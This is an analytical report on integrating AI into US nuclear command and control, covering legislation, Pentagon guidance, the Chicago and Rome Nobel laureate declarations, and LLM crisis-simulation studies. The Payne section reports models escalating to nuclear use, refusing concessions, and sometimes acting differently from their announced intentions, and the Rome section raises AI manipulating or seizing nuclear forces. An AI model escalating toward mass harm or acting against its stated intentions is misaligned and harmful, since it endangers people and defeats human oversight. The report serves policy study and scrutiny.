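The reply is strongest for jobs like maintenance and routing, where a human can define a good result in advance. It is weaker for presidential options, where speeding up the process may also take away the time to check them. It also tends to rest on the assumption that only one side speeds up. Keating borrows a comparison to the 2010 "flash crash" from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. In that crash, trading algorithms reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost about 9% within minutes, before human traders understood what was happening. Likewise, if two nuclear powers both use fast decision support, it might not gain either of them any time.

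### American policy since 2022

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. This is still the broadest American commitment, since "informing" could cover decision support. But a later administration could change the policy, and the review did not define which actions are critical.

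In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed a legal limit. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined this as human control over the choice and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. Congress never passed it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress in January 2025. It would have blocked a dead hand, but probably not the tools Cotton wanted, because it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human action.

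Markey tried again in July 2024 with an amendment to the annual defense bill, the Congressional Record's *SA 3035* (2024). It would have written the Posture Review's promise into law almost word for word, including the word "informing". The Senate did not act on the amendment, and the final act used different language.

Meanwhile the administration was seeking a similar promise from China. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing refused to limit the use of AI in its nuclear forces. But at a meeting in Peru in November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House summary quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024). Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. It is narrow, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Anderson said in July 2026 that,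 as far as he knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from the agreement.

Biden signed Congress' defense act on 23 December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* supports the "considered use" of AI to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, improve planning and model how the weapons work. It also makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle that "positive human actions" are required to execute a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also include validating messages from command authorities, which bears directly on Neuman's routing idea.

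In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped to develop the section, presents it as the first American policy on AI in NC3 and as a guarantee of human control. Both claims are overstated, because the Posture Review came first and the section contains no tests, deadlines or penalties. The section also covers less than Markey's amendment would have, since it requires human action in executing a decision but does not address informing one.

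A more recent bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer to addressing decision support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it in June 2026. It would set rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems whose AI recommends targets or "courses of action". A named commander would be accountable for each use of force, and the system would have to record its decision logic and show its operators how good its data was. But Schiff wrote the bill for weapons in general, and a planning tool at STRATCOM might not count as a weapon system.

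### Little guidance and low priority

Pentagon rules are harder to trace than laws. In September 2025 Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that, as far as his organization could see, the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" about integrating AI into NC3 (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). The Pentagon does have a general directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wolfsthal pointed out that it does not apply specifically to nuclear weapons, and Hirsh added that a senior official can waive its restrictions.

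At CSIS, Cotton had said he was probably one of the first combatant commanders to write an authoritative list of do's and don'ts for AI in his command. Wolfsthal may not have known about the list, or may not have counted it. If it covers NC3, some guidance did exist. But outsiders can't judge the list without reading it, and one command's rules would not cover the whole Pentagon. The Air Force alone owns about 68% of the NC3 architecture, by Cotton's estimate.

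The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common standard that STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would put into practice. No such standard appears to be public as of December 2026.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was getting lower priority. That makes the gap less alarming without contradicting Wolfsthal, because a department that isn't hurrying to put AI into NC3 has less immediate need of rules for it. But the Pentagon has moved quickly elsewhere, and it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. AI in those neighbouring systems could affect nuclear decisions indirectly, the risk that Cotton himself wanted researchers to study. The New Republic sees more movement toward nuclear AI than Scharre and Depp do, concluding from contracting records and commanders' statements that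 the AI used against Iran's leaders is now coming to the nuclear arsenal, in operations that take place before any launch.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's deputy for three years, succeeded him in late 2025 and still led STRATCOM in the summer of 2026. His position is close to Cotton's. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, he told senators that the president should remain the only person who can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. He also promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for NC3, the same words Cotton had used in Omaha, but his answers about NC3 did not mention AI by name. He was more open about AI at STRATCOM's 2026 conference where, according to Salem in *STRATCOM*, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's efforts as it modernized NC3 and the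 nuclear forces.

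## 2025 and 2026: the Nobel laureates' assembly and the reporting that followed

In 2025 the Outrider Foundation, which funds journalism about nuclear threats and climate change, gave Gault a two-year fellowship to report on AI and nuclear weapons. In an Angry Planet essay, he asked what General Cotton meant by AI, whether the military's systems would make things up as ChatGPT does, and what Russia and China thought about AI in nuclear forces. He also asked whether scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had just announced a partnership with OpenAI, were using LLMs in defense work. More hopefully, he asked whether AI could monitor missile silos or uranium enrichment plants as part of a treaty.

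Gault called LLMs "word calculators" and doubted that they had a place in a world free of nuclear danger, though he said he would wait for answers before making up his mind. The phrase understates what current models can do, but his doubt doesn't depend on it, since a very capable model can still make errors that nobody in a command post has time to check for.

Gault got much of his material from the Nobel laureates' meeting in Chicago in July 2025. His funder, Outrider, co-hosted the meeting, according to *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) by Pugwash, an organization of scientists that works to eliminate nuclear weapons. The University of Chicago doesn't list Outrider among the organizers, perhaps because hosting and organizing were different jobs. Gault had told readers about the fellowship, but the text of his later essay on the meeting doesn't mention Outrider's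 role.

Outrider's *Projects* page describes its fellows as autonomous, and nothing in Gault's work suggests that the foundation told him what to write. The foundation is more likely to have affected which subjects and people he covered. Outrider wants more attention for nuclear dangers, and it paid Gault to cover them, then helped gather dozens of worried experts in one building. Outrider (2025) also funded Joshua Keating's reporting on the same subject at Vox, so agreement between Gault and Keating is not entirely independent evidence.

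### The Chicago assembly

The assembly met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025 and ended on the 80th anniversary of Trinity, the first nuclear test. Two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, came up with the idea. The organizers included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group that sets the Doomsday Clock. On its website, the assembly describes the laureates as representing the world's "collective conscience" and the nuclear experts as supplying the knowledge.

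Most of the meeting was private, and the panel discussions, which covered AI in nuclear command, were off the record. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the participants disagreed about AI or what evidence they heard. The attendance is also uncertain. Pugwash and the Bulletin give about 20 laureates and 60 experts, while the university says that a group including 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the final declaration. The lower figures may count only those present to sign it.

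In that declaration, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked all states to talk more about the science, law and military effects of AI, and made three more specific requests of nuclear-armed states.

The first is "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight over nuclear command and control". This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it could extend to warning software and planning tools. But it bans nothing, and because "meaningful" has no agreed definition, any government could say it already complies.

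The declaration also calls for more time to check whether information is reliable and to judge whether using force is wise. This would change the most, because lack of time is the main argument for putting AI into the system. A president with hours to decide doesn't need software that drafts options in two minutes. The declaration doesn't specify where the time would come from, though giving up launch on warning would provide some.

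Finally, the declaration calls for a "two-person rule", under which at least two people would be involved in any decision about nuclear use. American launch crews already work under such a rule, but the president can order a launch alone. If "involved in" means "required to agree to", the United States would have to change who holds that authority, choose the second person and make sure that person can be reached within minutes. If it means "taking part in", a president who consults an adviser already satisfies the rule. A second person with a veto would be a good safeguard against a reckless or confused leader, but a weaker one against bad information, since both people might be reading the same AI-written summary.

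Gault summed this up as "Hell, keep two humans in the loop." His summary leaves out the request for more time, and without it the second human has little chance to object.

The university also reports that participants wanted satellites and AI to help detect nuclear tests. The declaration doesn't include this proposal, but it bears on Gault's question about treaties. Using AI to detect tests is much easier to justify than using it in a warning system, because inspectors would have days or weeks to investigate a false alarm.

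### What the experts called inevitable

Gault had gone to Chicago mainly to ask about AI. In *Which Way to Armageddon?*, he reports that the "dozen or so" people he spoke to warned that mixing AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and probably already happening. The headline of his August Wired article had made the same claim.

The essay gives the most space to Mallory Stewart, who was assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden and is now executive vice president of the Council on Strategic Risks. She regarded the combination as a fait accompli but, like many of the others, was less sure exactly what that meant. She named the dangers of AI that makes decisions, is open to cyberattack, or hallucinates (makes things up). She thought cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem. She wanted as much risk reduction and resilience as possible, and constant reassessment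 as AI changes.

Whether the experts were right depends on what they had in mind:

- **Rule-based warning software.** This has been in use for decades, so calling it inevitable adds nothing.
- **Machine learning that sorts intelligence and other data.** Here the claim is well supported. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes Admiral Correll telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". That mission is wider than NC3, however, and Correll was talking about analyzing data.
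- **An LLM that drafts options for a president.** This is plausible, and some commanders seem to want it, but no public evidence shows that it is in use.
- **A machine that decides to launch.** Nobody in Gault's essay predicts this, and several nuclear powers have promised the opposite. A reader who saw only the Wired headline could easily think that this was what the experts meant.

Gault found that a gloomy expectation was common among the people he spoke to, but a dozen conversations at one meeting can't settle the matter. They had come to an event about preventing nuclear war, he doesn't name most of them, and nuclear policy experts may know little about the software inside NC3. Their view still counts for something because, unlike contractors, who are partly making a sales pitch when they call military AI inevitable, arms controllers have no obvious reason to welcome the idea and concede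 ground by saying so.

"Inevitable" also makes the process sound more automatic than it is. Governments buy these systems one at a time and can turn any of them down. Stewart's advice to reduce the risks makes sense only if there are still choices to make.

Gault thought the declaration was a good start but worried about whether "anyone in power is listening". He ended with a 1999 speech by General George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, which the historian Alex Wellerstein read at the assembly's closing concert. Butler had gone through all 12,500 targets in the American war plan one by one, and came to see much of what he had taken on faith as wrong, fragile or "simply morally intolerable". Gault wrote that an AI could scan those targets in an instant but could not feel what Butler felt.

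The story supports human control less than Gault suggests. Butler doubted that anyone before him had examined every target, because the planners had divided the work into sections and each group handled only its own. The plan grew to some 10,000 weapons even with many humans in the loop. Reading all of it took a commander with authority and patience. Software that condenses a war plan into a page could make such complete readings rarer, even if a person still signs the page.

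### Is AI like the bomb?

The day after Gault learned about his fellowship, the Department of Energy, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, announced on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman also compared AI to nuclear weapons, but called on the United States and China to regulate it together, as the world once regulated those weapons.

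Stewart thought the comparison was faulty. She told Gault that AI's underlying capacity changes, while a nuclear weapon's stays the same even as weapons programs change. Rules written for one generation of AI may therefore miss the dangers of the next. She also worried that an arms-race attitude and a retreat from regulation would make every problem with AI worse.

Gault returned to the comparison in his podcast interview with Ankit Panda on 4 March 2026. The topics in the episode notes include whether AI needs its own Non-Proliferation Treaty or a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Another is the idea that silicon could play the role of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb.

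That idea has some merit. Nuclear treaties can rely on inspectors to measure fissile material, which is hard to make. Advanced chips are also hard to make, so governments can use them to partly track who can train the largest models. The idea works badly for NC3, though, because a trained model is a file that people can copy, and one that ranks nuclear options might run on a few servers in a bunker. An inspector who counted the servers would learn nothing about what the software does or how much officers rely on it.

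Gault's other fellowship work includes *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter* (Gault, 2025), about a data center for nuclear weapons scientists. The subject is related to nuclear command and control but separate from it, because those scientists work on the weapons and don't command them.

### Payne's simulated crises

The podcast notes also link to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had LLMs play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

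On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

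At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. This effect of deadlines is probably the most worrying result for nuclear command, where a decision may be due within minutes.

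The press coverage made the models sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than the data does. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 64% of its games. The 95% figure is also a share of games, and a long game counts even if it has only one strike. Payne's data suggest that at most about a tenth of all moves were at the level of tactical use or above. Even the university's account is confusing, because the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the number for threats, while the text also uses it for tactical use. Both are correct because the two figures happen to be the same.

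The rule for accidents is a more serious problem. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with something one to three steps more violent. Accidents never made an action less violent, although a garbled order in a real crisis can also prevent an attack. With an average of about 13 such actions per game and a 10% risk each time, roughly three games in four would have at least one accident, but the actual figure was 86%.

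Three of Payne's games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. The other two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a wider tactical campaign in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Payne says this clearly in several places, but elsewhere he writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. Some of the tactical strikes behind the 95% figure may have been accidents too.

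The game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint usually lost, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models this way. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. The one in which Gemini chose all-out war included a warning to both players that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

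League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got quite different results with their own game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two sides found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more than the model. Panda and his co-author Andrew Reddie attribute escalation to the training text, which contains far more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't rule out that explanation.

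If League and Dawson are right, Payne's 95% reflects his game more than LLMs in general. That isn't very reassuring for decision support, because a military staff always has an objective. A commander who wants a particular outcome would instruct a planning tool at STRATCOM, which is closer to the version of the game that ended in nuclear strikes.

Payne doesn't think anyone will give an LLM control of the missiles. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he says he is concerned about models that advise human strategists. His study has no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced the three he tested. But it does show that a model can be cautious in one setting and reckless in another, so a developer who tests a planning tool only in calm conditions could badly misjudge it.

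### From Chicago to Rome

A second and larger assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. The group behind the Chicago meeting initiated it with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Unlike the Chicago meeting, this assembly had AI in its title. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

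Their statement, known as the Rome Declaration, is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It goes beyond the Chicago text in several ways:

- It calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Chicago had only asked each nuclear state to ensure human control.
- It says outright that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.
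- It names ways to gain time, including lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning.
- It asks nuclear states to carry out "fail-safe reviews", which would look for ways that AI could manipulate their forces or take control of them.
- It covers AI development in general, with a call for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier and for developers to be liable for how their models behave.

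The Rome text omits the two-person rule that was in the Chicago text, and it does not address a president's power to order a launch alone.

The treaty proposal depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration doesn't define. The word implies that some integration is acceptable, a position close to Stewart's. But a government could sign such a treaty and then claim that none of its own systems are reckless. The participants seem to have known that the terms were a problem, since Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that they repeatedly discussed how to define meaningful human control.

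Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, made more specific proposals in his speech to the assembly. He called a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He suggested keeping AI early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority, and not using AI to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. Those rules would make "reckless" specific enough to debate. The ban on using AI to select targets could also rule out part of what Cotton wanted, since quickly preparing options for a president may well involve choosing targets.

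Governments have so far been willing to repeat the general promise. Kimball cites a report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in which the United States pledges to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, and a Russian report from May 2026 that gives human judgment a "decisive role". In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states that had not published such policies to do so. Governments have been less willing to accept binding rules. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, after the five nuclear powers in the treaty insisted on removing language that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations.
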